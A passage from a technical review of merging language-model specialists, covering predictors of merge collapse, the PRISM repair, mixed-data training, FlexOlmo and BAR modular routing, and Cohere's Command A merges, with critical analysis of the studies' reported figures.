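They then merged all 28 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B specialists by each method. Similarity between hidden states was significantly related to the loss for every method except DARE, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.006. None of the four measures of conflict between weights was significantly related to the loss (p ≥ 0.085). With 28 pairs, these p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 for hidden states and at most about 0.33 for weights. Hidden states therefore predicted the loss better than weights did, but left most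 of the variation unexplained. The pairs also came from only eight specialists, so they provide less evidence than 28 independent merges would.

For larger merges, Cao and colleagues gave each specialist a difficulty score, the reciprocal of its average similarity to the others. On GLUE, this score correlated at about 0.89 with the specialist's smallest loss under any method. Without WNLI and QQP, the correlation dropped to about 0.6 across the remaining six tasks.

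The similarity scale is also relative to each group of specialists. The closest pair scores 1 and the most distant pair 0, even if all the specialists are compatible, so a score that indicates danger in one group may not indicate it in another.

Cao and colleagues used the difficulty score to replace the worst specialist in one LoRA group. The worst loss fell from 70.8% to 17.8% with one replacement and 19.1% with another. A random replacement might have worked nearly as well. If a third of random groups have no loss above 30%, and losses are independent, then only about 13% of specialists lose more than 30%.

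### Interference in the weights

Lee and colleagues try to predict collapse from the task vectors before anyone builds the merge. They define the interference at one weight as the mean of the squared changes minus the square of the mean change:

interference = mean(τ²) − [mean(τ)]²

Suppose one specialist raises a weight by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.2. The interference is the variance of these changes. Their mean square is (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10 and their squared mean is 0.01, so the interference is 0.09. If both specialists had raised the weight by 0.4, the interference would be zero, no matter how much harm that change did.

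Their score treats each specialist's change as a shared signal plus independent noise. Averaging *K* specialists divides the variance of the noise by *K*, and a coefficient *c* multiplies its standard deviation by *c*. If *I* is the average interference over the merged weights, then

score = *c*√(*I*/*K*)

Lee and colleagues' setup differs from ordinary averaging in three ways. They first shrink every task vector to the length of the shortest one. They also multiply the averaged vector by *c*, which is 1/*K* by default, so a merge of two specialists moves half as far from the base as the average would. Finally, they merge only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and keep the base model's attention layers.

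Lee and colleagues call a merge destructive if its average on six benchmarks is more than 10 points below the base model's, or if its perplexity exceeds 100. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 8.6. Of the 22 merges, seven were destructive and the other fifteen were harmless, meaning at most one point below the base. They chose a threshold of 1.9 × 10⁻³ from the first nine merges. Five of the seven destructive merges exceeded it, and none of the harmless ones did.

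Lee and colleagues made fourteen advance predictions, and twelve were correct. Nine of the fourteen merges were harmless, so always predicting "harmless" would have been right nine times. The score identified three of the other five with no false alarms. That is useful, but the examples are not very diverse. Four of the five destructive merges it flagged combine a Qwen2.5 coding model with a mathematics or reasoning model, and they trained the fifth pair themselves.

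The two destructive merges that the score missed help explain what it measures. The table compares them with two other merges based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Specialists | Score (× 10⁻³) | Base model's average | Merged model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math + Coder | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Math + Finance | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Coder + Coder-Instruct | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| Math + Coder + Instruct | 0.04 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

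Coder and Coder-Instruct are closely related and changed the base model in similar ways, so their interference was low, but the merge still collapsed. Replacing interference with the mean square alone, without subtracting the squared mean, separated the merges that collapsed from those that did not in all 22 cases. Because Lee and colleagues gave all the task vectors the same length, this measure depends only on *c*, *K* and how far the least-changed specialist had moved from the base. The evidence therefore suggests that the size of the changes predicts collapse better than disagreement between specialists does.

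Size also explains why adding Instruct made the Math and Coder merge harmless. The score fell by a factor of about 100, but the changes in *c* and *K* account for less than a factor of two. Instruct's task vector must have been very short, which shrank the changes from the other two specialists.

Sign disagreement predicted collapse worse than chance. When Lee and colleagues merged between two and eight lightly trained specialists, the share of interference due to opposing signs rose from 0.34 to 0.70. Accuracy still stayed within a point of the base model's. Small, unrelated changes often have opposite signs without doing any harm.

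Combining a specialist's feed-forward layers with the base model's attention layers may itself cause damage. Lee and colleagues found that including attention hardly affected their repair method, but they did not report the same check for plain averages. When Sigrist and Waldis averaged complete Qwen2.5 7B models, the results usually scored between the parent models. Repeating the destructive merges with all the weights would show how much of the collapse comes from leaving out the specialists' attention layers.

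### A repair that stays close to the base model

PRISM, the repair that Lee and colleagues propose, averages the task vectors first and then moves each entry, δ, towards zero by a fixed amount, λ:

new δ = sign(δ) × max(0, |δ| − λ), with λ = σ√(2 ln *n*)

Here σ is the square root of a layer's average interference, and *n* is the number of weights merged in that layer. With roughly 100 million weights, λ is about 6σ. If the interference in a layer averaged 0.09, as in the example above, λ would be about 1.8, and the average change of 0.1 would fall below it and disappear. PRISM lowers the threshold if necessary to keep about 0.1% of the entries in each matrix. If opposing signs account for less than a tenth of the interference, PRISM leaves the average unchanged. Both destructive merges that the score missed met this condition, so PRISM did not repair them.

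Lee and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-7B Math and Coder merge on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Mathematics specialist | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 | 56.2 |
| Code specialist | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
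| TIES | 65.8 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 43.0 |
| PRISM | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

PRISM did far better than the other merges, but it scored below the unmerged base model on all four tests. On MATH-500, it scored 23.4 points below the mathematics specialist. PRISM prevented a collapse but did not preserve the skills that would justify merging these models.

PRISM's total change to the base model was 2.2% of the length of the plain average's. As a control, Lee and colleagues shrank the plain average's change to the same length. The shrunken version scored 68.1 on the six benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for PRISM and 68.0 for the base, so staying close to the base model was enough to avoid collapse. Tripling PRISM's threshold produced the same weights, because the rule that keeps 0.1% of the entries had already determined which ones survived in every layer. The interference calculation therefore had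 little influence on this repair.

In a separate coding evaluation with different prompts, PRISM beat the base model on HumanEval by 65.9 to 62.8, a difference of about five of the test's 164 problems. With the prompts used for the table, the base model scored higher. PRISM was also slightly ahead on the other three coding tests in the separate evaluation. It may keep a little coding skill, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that it prevents collapse.

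### Weights or hidden states

Cao and colleagues found weight statistics nearly uninformative, while Lee and colleagues predicted collapse from weights alone, but the two studies used different statistics. Cao and colleagues measured the angle between task vectors, the share of weights with opposite signs, and two ratios that divide the differences between task vectors by their total size. Making every task vector a hundred times longer leaves all four measures unchanged but multiplies the interference by 10,000. Lee and colleagues also found that relative measures such as sign disagreement failed, so the two studies agree on that point.

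The specialists differed too. Lee and colleagues' scores ranged from 0.002 × 10⁻³ for two closely related chat models to 5.19 × 10⁻³ for the pair they trained. Cao and colleagues tested their predictors on eight specialists they had trained from one base model on short classification tasks. If those specialists moved similar distances from the base, distance could not explain which pairs failed, but the paper does not report the distances.

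Because they define failure differently, they also count the same result differently. PRISM's score of 30.2 on MATH-500 is a merging loss of 44% relative to the mathematics specialist, yet Lee and colleagues count the merge as repaired. Large weight changes may predict when a model breaks down altogether, while distant hidden states may predict when it loses a specialist's skill.

*One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) gives some support to looking at hidden states. Its translation specialists used largely the same neurons but developed incompatible representations in their upper layers. Merging worked better when the specialists translated into the same language, though the merged models still performed worse than the separate ones. These findings explain failures after the fact, which is easier than predicting them. Cao and colleagues' last-layer distances may also partly reflect the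 specialists' answers, since models that answer the same input in different words must differ just before the output.

A decisive experiment would vary the size of the weight changes separately from the distance between hidden states. Researchers could choose some pairs of specialists with similar hidden states and others with distant ones, then merge all the weights of each pair at several coefficients. They would need to state both predictions in advance and compare the merged models' written answers with those of the base model and the specialists. If pairs with equally large changes collapsed only when their hidden states were far apart, Cao and colleagues' explanation would gain support. If collapse depended on the size of the changes, whatever the distance, Lee and colleagues' approach would be the better guide.

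Coder and Coder-Instruct would be a good pair to test first. Their hidden states are probably similar, so Cao and colleagues' measure might give no warning. Adding the base model to the comparison could change that, because the base gets half of the weight in Lee and colleagues' two-model merges.

### Text that breaks down partway through

Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, found that parts of merged models' text could degenerate even when overall performance appeared to improve. They used task arithmetic, TIES, and TIES with DARE to bring models closer to human preferences. Their sixteen models had between 7 and 70 billion weights. Some merges interpolated between models, while others extrapolated past a fine-tuned model in the direction of its training.

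Lee and colleagues saw extreme failures in their coding tests, including runs of zeros, random tokens from several languages, empty code blocks and repeated prompts. Multiple-choice tests can miss such failures because they usually compare the probabilities of listed answers without requiring the model to write. When Lee and colleagues removed small entries from the averaged task vector but left the remaining ones at full size, the GSM8K score was 19.2 points lower than with PRISM, while the average score on five multiple-choice benchmarks was only 1.4 points lower.

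If each token has a 0.1% chance of sending the text off course, a 500-token answer has about a 39% chance of going wrong. Hitit and colleagues' multiple-choice scores for random merges are therefore weak evidence of how reliably those models write.

Extrapolating too far can also cause a general decline. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) added a task vector to the pretrained version of Google's Gemma-3-12B with coefficients from 1.1 to 2.0, and one benchmark score fell from 55.1 to 0.6 over that range. A coefficient above one is therefore risky even with only one task vector, when specialists cannot interfere with one another.

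### Longer training and separate pretraining

Lee and colleagues tested how longer training affects a merge by continuing to pretrain two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merged model averaged 55.4, close to the base model's 56.1. They then trained both copies on about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Perplexity improved from 16.7 to 12.2 on Japanese and from 7.2 to 7.0 on biomedical text, but the merged model's average fell to 35.8.

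The second stage changed both the length of training and the learning rate, so it does not show that length alone caused the collapse. At the original learning rate, the interference score grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. If that trend continued, the score would cross the threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens, but nobody trained the pair that far. The six benchmarks did not test Japanese or biomedical text, so they cannot show whether the harmless merge was useful in either domain.

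Jyothish Pari of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a similar tension between specialisation and compatibility. As mathematics and code specialists trained for longer, each improved on its own task, but their combined loss on a task requiring both skills fell at first and later rose. He combined the models' activations instead of their weights, so compatibility can decline even without weight averaging.

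*Are We Merging the Right Models?* recommends training specialists past their best validation score if the merging method discards part of each task vector, as TIES and DARE do. The right stopping point may therefore depend on the merging method, and a specialist's validation score is a poor way to choose it.

### Training specialists on mixed data

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, try to prevent collapse by changing how the specialists are trained. They first merged a mathematics specialist and a code specialist, both based on Qwen3-4B-Base. As they gave the code specialist more weight, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from about 85% to below 50%. When each specialist instead trained on a mix of 70% data from its own subject and 30% from the other, the merged models did well on both subjects over a wide range of merging coefficients.

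Merging a model trained to answer briefly with one trained to reason at length produced a different failure. The merged model behaved like whichever parent had the larger coefficient and largely ignored instructions about which mode to use. Specialists trained on a mixture of short and long answers kept the two modes separate after merging.

The full method works in rounds:

1. Train one specialist per objective from the current shared model. The first round uses separate data, while later rounds use mixtures.
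2. Merge the specialists with many sets of coefficients and test the results.
3. Make the merge with the best average score the next shared model.
4. For each specialist, find the coefficients that improve its objective most without lowering the others below set limits, and use them to choose its next data mixture.

The last step assumes that merging specialists in given proportions approximates training on their data in those proportions. Returning to a shared model after each round also stops the specialists from drifting steadily apart.

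Kim and colleagues tested their iterative method on mathematics, code and instruction following, using Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B. It had the highest average score on both models and also beat a single model trained on one chosen data mixture. It used 70% to 75% as much training budget as ordinary specialists, not counting the testing of candidate merges.

The iterative method did not have an advantage on every test. On MATH, it scored 82.4, below both a tuned merge of ordinary specialists (83.1) and the Qwen mathematics specialist (84.4). Single-objective specialists can therefore merge well on some measures when researchers tune the coefficients.

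Mixed training requires each specialist to train on examples from the other subjects, so it is useful for a company that has all the data and wants a simpler way to balance several skills, but not for separate owners who cannot share data. Those owners could use public substitutes, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this, since they drew every mixture from the datasets they used for the individual specialists.

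## Experiments on specialists joined by a router

In each round of McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging, owners train copies of the current model on their own data, and a server averages the weights they return, giving more influence to owners with more data. If owner *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* examples and returns the weights θₖ, the next round starts from Σ(*n*ₖ/*n*)θₖ.

### Why federated averages drift

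Taking many training steps in each round reduces communication, but when the owners' data differ, each extra step moves their copies of the model further towards different solutions. This effect is called client drift.

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*. The first owner's loss is ½*w*², which is lowest at *w* = 0, and the second owner's is 2(*w* − 10)², which is lowest at *w* = 10. The average of the two losses is lowest at *w* = 8, because the second owner's loss rises more steeply. If both owners have the same amount of data and use a step size of 0.1, federated averaging settles at these values:

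| Local steps per round | Final weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 24.8 |
| Until each copy stops improving | 5.0 | 31.3 |

Further rounds don't help, since each one ends where it began. With identical data, both copies would move toward the same value, so there would be no drift. The last row corresponds to averaging finished specialists, so merging is the extreme case of client drift.

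Shorter rounds reduce the drift but require more data transfer. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight. Every owner has to download and upload that amount in each round, on a shared schedule.

### Combining the specialists once

Branch-Train-Merge, introduced in 2022, removes the rounds. Each owner copies a common model, trains the copy alone and hands it over at the end. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, describe the next step as averaging the models' weights, while Shi and colleagues describe it as averaging their outputs. According to Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang (2025), in *MixtureKit*, the method allows both, since users can merge the specialists to save computation or run the most relevant ones for better results.

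In the output version, a specialist has more influence when it predicts the prompt well. If Lᵢ(x) is specialist *i*'s loss on prompt x, its weight is

wᵢ(x) = exp(−Lᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ(x)/T)

where a smaller T favours the best specialist more strongly. With T = 1, specialists with losses of 2 and 3 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The system then combines their output scores for each token, using the same weights throughout the answer.

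Branch-Train-MiX (2024) builds a single network instead. It keeps each specialist's feed-forward layers as separate expert modules, averages the remaining layers, such as attention, and adds routers. The whole network then trains on the combined data, which again requires pooling everyone's text. Chamma and colleagues note that developers can train only the routers and freeze everything else, with slightly worse performance.

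A variant called Branch-Train-Stitch leaves every model whole and trains small layers that pass information between them. This design makes adding a specialist easier but requires enough memory for all the complete models.

### Training FlexOlmo's modules apart

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in July 2025, still uses modules and routers but without the joint training. This is difficult because modules trained in isolation have not learned to work together. Shi and colleagues found that simply continuing to train each copy on its own data made the copies diverge too much to combine.

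Their solution is to have every owner train new modules alongside the same frozen public ones. Each owner duplicates the public model's feed-forward layers, so that each layer has two modules with identical weights. The owner then trains only the new module and its entry in the router on their own data, and everything from the public model, including the attention layers, stays frozen. Each new module therefore learns to work with the public one, and since the public module is the same for every owner, modules from different owners should also work together.

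The router works by comparing scores. It holds one list of numbers, rᵢ, for each module, and the module's score for a token with hidden state x is

score = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. At each layer, FlexOlmo runs the four highest-scoring modules out of eight and combines their outputs in proportions that depend on the scores.

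A router is usually trained on all the data, with all the modules competing. FlexOlmo instead trains each owner's router entry against only the public one, then stacks the entries. The public entry stays frozen so that everyone's scores use the same reference point. A separate text-embedding model converts 1,000 of the owner's documents into vectors, and their average is the starting value of the owner's entry, rᵢ. When Shi and colleagues started from random values instead, the finished entries were very similar, which made it harder to combine several modules.

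The bias, bᵢ, addresses a weakness of training in pairs. The mathematics module's router entry was trained only against the public module, on mathematics text, so it never learned to score below a code or news module. A negative bias lowers the module's score, so the module wins only if its original score is higher by a margin. If the mathematics module scores 1.5 on a legal sentence and the public module scores 1.0, a bias of −1 reduces the mathematics score to 0.5 and the public module wins. On an equation where the scores are 4.0 and 1.0, the same bias reduces the mathematics score to 3.0, and the mathematics module still wins.

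An optional last step tunes the router on public text. Each owner trains a small classifier to tell its own documents from public ones and uses it to select the public documents most like its own. No private text leaves the owner, but the selection reveals something about what the private data contain.

### Four modules

Shi and colleagues first compared the methods using four modules, one each for public text, mathematics, educational text and code. The table gives results for three of the eight groups of tests and the average over all eight.

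| | Multiple choice | Mathematics | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 68.4 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics specialist | 63.8 | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Code specialist | 38.7 | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Plain weight average | 70.6 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, public data only | 69.6 | 16.8 | 6.4 | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 69.0 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without coordinated training or router tuning | 64.4 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 38.8 |
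| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 71.1 | 51.5 | 18.2 | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 71.0 | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted mixture, equal compute | 68.0 | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Unrestricted mixture, equal data | 73.3 | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo beat Branch-Train-Merge, the best earlier method, by 4.4 points, but most of that lead comes from mathematics. Without the mathematics tests, FlexOlmo averages 47.4 and Branch-Train-Merge 46.5, and Branch-Train-Merge was better at code. Branch-Train-Merge may do poorly at mathematics because it chooses specialists by how well they predict the prompt. A word problem reads much like ordinary prose, so a general model can predict it about as well as the mathematics specialist can, even though it's far worse at finding the answer. FlexOlmo's router instead chooses specialists for each token at every layer.

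Picking one specialist per question can also work if the choice is good. Shi and colleagues had a language model classify each question and send it to a single specialist, and the mathematics score was 41.5 with one classifier and 21.5 with another.

Coordinated training mattered most among the parts tested. Without it, the average fell by 7.9 points and the mathematics score dropped from 51.5 to 19.3. Removing the bias lowered the average by 0.9 points, and starting the router from random values lowered it by another 1.4. The comparison removes the whole coordination procedure, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from keeping the attention layers frozen and how much from training next to the public module.

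The unrestricted mixtures are the closest comparison here to joint training, because they have the same kind of architecture as FlexOlmo but train on all the data together. FlexOlmo scored 1.5 points higher than the unrestricted mixture with the same training compute, which trained on half as much data. I would give this lead little weight because the evaluation had only 100 questions per subtask. The unrestricted mixture trained on the same data as FlexOlmo, with twice the compute, scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo and almost 10 points higher on code.

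FlexOlmo achieved about three quarters of the improvement that pooling the data would have brought. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* calls this "very close", which is generous, but the larger improvement isn't available to owners who can't pool their data.

### Eight modules and the 41% claim

FlexOlmo's average over eleven groups of tests rose to 52.4 with four more modules, for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit. The public model averaged 42.4 and Branch-Train-Merge averaged 47.6. This time the evaluation used up to 1,000 questions per subtask.

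The gain over the public model is 24%, but the paper's abstract reports an average relative improvement of 41%, and the conference version by Shi and colleagues repeats that figure. Neither version explains the calculation. The gain in the four-module test, from 36.9 to 47.8, is 30%, so it doesn't match the 41% either.

One calculation comes close to the headline figure. Shi and colleagues list six groups of tests on which the specialists are strong: reasoning, mathematics, news, poetry, scientific literature and code. Across those six, FlexOlmo outscored the public model by 40.8% without router tuning and by 42.6% with it. If the headline figure comes from the untuned result, it leaves out the five groups where private data had the least room to improve scores. But with so many possible subsets, the match could easily be a coincidence. The full table supports a figure of 24%.

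Low starting scores also make relative gains larger. The public model scored 8.2 on mathematics and 1.1 on code, and these two groups account for about half of FlexOlmo's ten-point gain.

Ai2 also writes that the combined model keeps or even enhances each specialist's abilities, but this was true only for news and scientific literature. The model kept 90% of the mathematics specialist's improvement over the public model, 81% of the code specialist's and 73% of the creative-writing specialist's. Most weight averages keep much smaller shares.

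Router tuning raised the average score from 51.3 to 52.4, mostly by improving answers to reading and trivia questions, but it lowered the mathematics score from 52.1 to 48.5. Owners who can't find suitable public substitutes would therefore lose little by skipping the tuning.

Shi and colleagues also applied the method to a stronger public model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Adding mathematics and code modules raised its average score from 43.1 to 52.8. OLMo-2 7B, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) continued from the same checkpoint with the same training compute, reached 49.8. The three-module model has more than twice as many weights as OLMo-2, so part of its advantage could come from size.

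### Removing the news module

Deleting FlexOlmo's news module required no retraining. The deletion made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks. Shi and colleagues show the changes in a chart but give no exact figures in the text.

Removing the news module put little of FlexOlmo's performance at risk. The public model already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 77.7 for the news specialist and 80.7 for the complete FlexOlmo model, so a return to the public model's level would lower the score by fewer than five points. In the test, a model continues an article from its first 32 tokens and another language model grades the result for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency, so a good grade doesn't require any knowledge from the news collection. Deleting the mathematics module would have been more informative, because almost all of FlexOlmo's mathematical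 ability came with the specialist data.

The test shows that the other modules can work without the deleted one. Router tuning complicates the claim that nothing else learned from the news data, because it trains every router entry on public documents chosen because they resemble each owner's text.

### Separate fine-tuning with BAR

FlexOlmo combines models at the pretraining stage, before they learn to follow instructions. In April 2026, Morrison and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FlexOlmo, extended the approach to fine-tuned models with a method called BAR ("Branch-Adapt-Route"). They started from a chat model with 7 billion weights and added modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

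Each module can go through its own sequence of training stages, and BAR unfreezes more of the shared layers as the sequence goes on:

1. In mid-training, which continues pretraining on text from one subject, only the new module and its router learn.
2. In supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the layers that read and produce tokens learn too.
3. In reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, all the shared layers learn.

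The mathematics and code specialists went through all three stages, while the tool-use and safety specialists needed only the second. A frozen copy of the chat model's feed-forward layers serves as the anchor throughout.

FlexOlmo's stricter freezing didn't work here. Calling a tool requires new special tokens, and a model whose token layers are frozen can't learn what they mean. The tool-use specialist scored 20.3 with these layers frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model's reward stayed flat when the shared layers were frozen.

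The shared layers of the four specialists then differ, so BAR averages them, which makes it partly a weight-merging method. This works better than the collapsed merges would suggest, probably because the attention layers hadn't changed enough to conflict. They change only during reinforcement learning, where the learning rate was 6 × 10⁻⁷, about 1,500 times smaller than in mid-training. When Morrison and colleagues averaged complete models after mid-training, the result scored 6.5 overall and 0.0 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which the original chat model scored 59.3.

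Finally, BAR trains only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data from every subject.

| | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 |
| Weight average after mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 |
| Weight average without mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| Continued fine-tuning | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 |
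| Branch-Train-MiX, router training only | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 |

The overall score also includes knowledge, reasoning and safety, and the safety tests contribute about a third of BAR's gain over the original model.

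Retraining with mid-training is the fairest comparison because it applies the same stages as BAR to all the subjects together. It scored 1.4 points higher than BAR overall and almost 10 points higher on code. BAR's advantage over retraining without mid-training could come from the mid-training data as much as from the modules.

Branch-Train-MiX did better than BAR on mathematics and tool use, and its low code score accounts for the entire difference between their overall scores. Neither study tested Branch-Train-MiX in its original form, which trains the whole network on all the data. Shi and colleagues ran the joint training stage on public data alone, and Morrison and colleagues trained only the router at that stage. The original form might have scored higher in both studies.

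### Skills that BAR lost

Morrison and colleagues claim in their abstract that BAR can update individual modules with "no degradation to existing domains", but the combined model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, further than under either kind of retraining. Its score fell from 20.0 to 11.4 on AlpacaEval and from 77.8 to 66.0 on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions.

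Most of this damage occurred before the modules were combined. The four specialists, each paired with the frozen anchor, scored between 38.1 and 42.5 on chat. Changes to the attention layers can't fully explain the damage, because those layers didn't change in the safety and tool-use specialists. Keeping the old feed-forward layers doesn't preserve a skill if other modules also contribute to the output.

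The losses would have been worse without general examples in each specialist's training data. A mathematics specialist fine-tuned only on mathematics examples scored 15.7 on chat. With general examples mixed in, it scored 40.9 and got better at mathematics too.

Some interference also appeared as the model grew. Morrison and colleagues retrained the router after adding each module and conclude that the modules do not interfere, because the mathematics average barely moved. That average combines two tests that went in opposite directions:

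| Modules besides the anchor | MATH | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.0 | 75.8 | 57.9 |
| + Code | 37.3 | 79.8 | 58.5 |
| + Tool use | 32.4 | 80.6 | 56.5 |
| + Safety | 31.6 | 80.8 | 56.2 |

The model lost about a fifth of its score on MATH, the harder test, while it improved on the school problems in GSM8K.

Replacing a module worked better. A newer code module raised the combined model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other group's score fell by more than half a point. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics module raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2, with equally small losses elsewhere. This may be BAR's most useful result for a developer who wants to improve one skill at a time.

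BAR is less suitable for owners with confidential data because its router needs a sample from every subject in one place, whereas FlexOlmo can do without shared examples. Even a five per cent sample of a hospital's records would disclose confidential data. Public substitutes like those FlexOlmo uses might be enough, though Morrison and colleagues trained their router on samples of the real fine-tuning data.

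### Memory and running cost

A router saves computation only if it can leave most modules idle. FlexOlmo's scores on MMLU stopped improving once four of the eight modules were active. BAR needs nearly all of its modules:

| Active modules | Overall | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 |

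When the router could run any two of the five modules, the score on mathematics was 23.4, although the anchor and the mathematics module alone had scored 57.9. The router apparently often failed to select that pair. Running four or five modules hides this weakness because the right ones are then almost certain to be included.

The next table compares how many weights each system stores and uses. Each module added to FlexOlmo has about 4.3 billion weights. I used that figure to estimate BAR's size because both projects build on the same 7-billion-weight architecture. I calculated memory at two bytes per weight.

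| System | Weights stored | Weights used per token | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 7 billion | 7 billion | 14 GB |
| BAR, five modules, all active | about 24 billion | about 24 billion | about 48 GB |
| FlexOlmo, eight modules, four active | 37 billion | 20 billion | 74 GB |
| Ensemble of eight, best two active | 56 billion | 14 billion | 112 GB |

FlexOlmo needs about five times the memory of a dense model and nearly three times the computation per token. An ensemble that runs only two specialists after all eight models have read the prompt needs more memory than FlexOlmo but less computation per generated token. Neither paper compares its system with a dense model of 20 billion or more weights trained on the same data, which a developer with the same running budget and no restrictions on data might build.

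BAR reduces the amount of training needed during development. If a developer retrains on every subject each time a new one arrives, four additions require 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of training, compared with four for BAR. This is why Morrison and colleagues describe the total amount of retraining as quadratic in the number of subjects. A developer who collects all four datasets and retrains once also needs only four units. Replacing the anchor currently means retraining every module, so the savings last only while the original model remains good enough.

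### One laboratory and simulated owners

In each project, a single group of researchers acted as all the data owners. They used the same code, training settings and architecture for every module, and could inspect all the data. Separate organisations would make mistakes that nobody else could see, and some would have far less text than the experiments used. The smallest collection in FlexOlmo, from Reddit, contained 9.9 billion tokens, and each module trained on 50 billion tokens, with text repeated where necessary. An owner would also need hardware that can run a network of more than 11 billion weights and train over a third of them.

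The simulated collections were unusually easy to tell apart. Shi and colleagues' classifiers could distinguish each one from public text with more than 95% accuracy, which suggests that a router could also separate them easily. Two hospitals or two banks, by contrast, hold similar text. FlexOlmo's collections were disjoint by design, but two such owners may hold copies of the same documents. In that case, deleting one owner's module would leave the other's copies in the model.

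The researchers also prepared some of the data with the tests in mind. For the Reddit collection, they searched for relevant forums with queries adapted from MMLU's test questions, then had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite the posts as academic questions in similar formats. In a separate experiment that mixed Reddit and web text, the rewriting raised the MMLU score from 62% to 66%. Real data owners would have prepared their records for their own purposes and would care more about their own tasks than about public benchmarks.

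Ai2 has released FlexOlmo's weights and code, so other laboratories can check the benchmark results. It also invited organisations with sensitive data to take part. A demanding trial would involve several data owners from one field, with overlapping records and their own engineers. It would compare the combined model with what each owner could have achieved alone.

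## What developers and public projects report

A company that owns all its training data might still train specialists separately so that its teams can work at the same time and choose their own methods. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, built a 111-billion-weight model this way and described the process in *Command A* (2025).

### Twelve specialists in one released model

Cohere merged specialists at two points in Command A's training:

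1. It fine-tuned the pretrained model to follow instructions.
2. It trained six copies of the result on different data. Their subjects were code, mathematics, safety, multilingual text, long documents, and answering questions from retrieved documents.
3. It merged the six specialists into one model.
4. It made six new copies of the merged model and trained them on rewards or on pairs of better and worse answers.
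5. It merged those six as well, then trained the result further on human preferences, a stage it calls polishing.

Both merges were weighted averages:

θ(merged) = *w*₁θ₁ + *w*₂θ₂ + … + *w*₆θ₆, with *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₆ = 1

Giving one specialist more weight therefore takes weight from the others. Cohere chose the weights by hand and by trying small changes to the best candidate so far. Increasing a specialist's weight usually improved results in its own subject, but losses in other subjects were much harder to predict. SLERP and task vectors did not significantly improve results, which fits the success of plain averaging in Hitit and colleagues' merges of public models.

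Computing an average takes little time, but Cohere tracked about 500 performance measures, so testing the candidate merges became the bottleneck. Academic studies usually optimise one or a few scores and treat the specialists as fixed, whereas Cohere also changed the specialists. It built merges that each left out one specialist to find which ones were harming the others. Small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' training data sometimes caused damage. Mixing some data from other subjects into each specialist's training helped, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Cohere concluded that consistency between specialists matters more than how good each one is.

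Merging lowered scores by an average of 1.8% from the specialists' level, and most measures stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist. Code scores dropped the most, and FlexOlmo and BAR also fell furthest behind training on pooled data in code.

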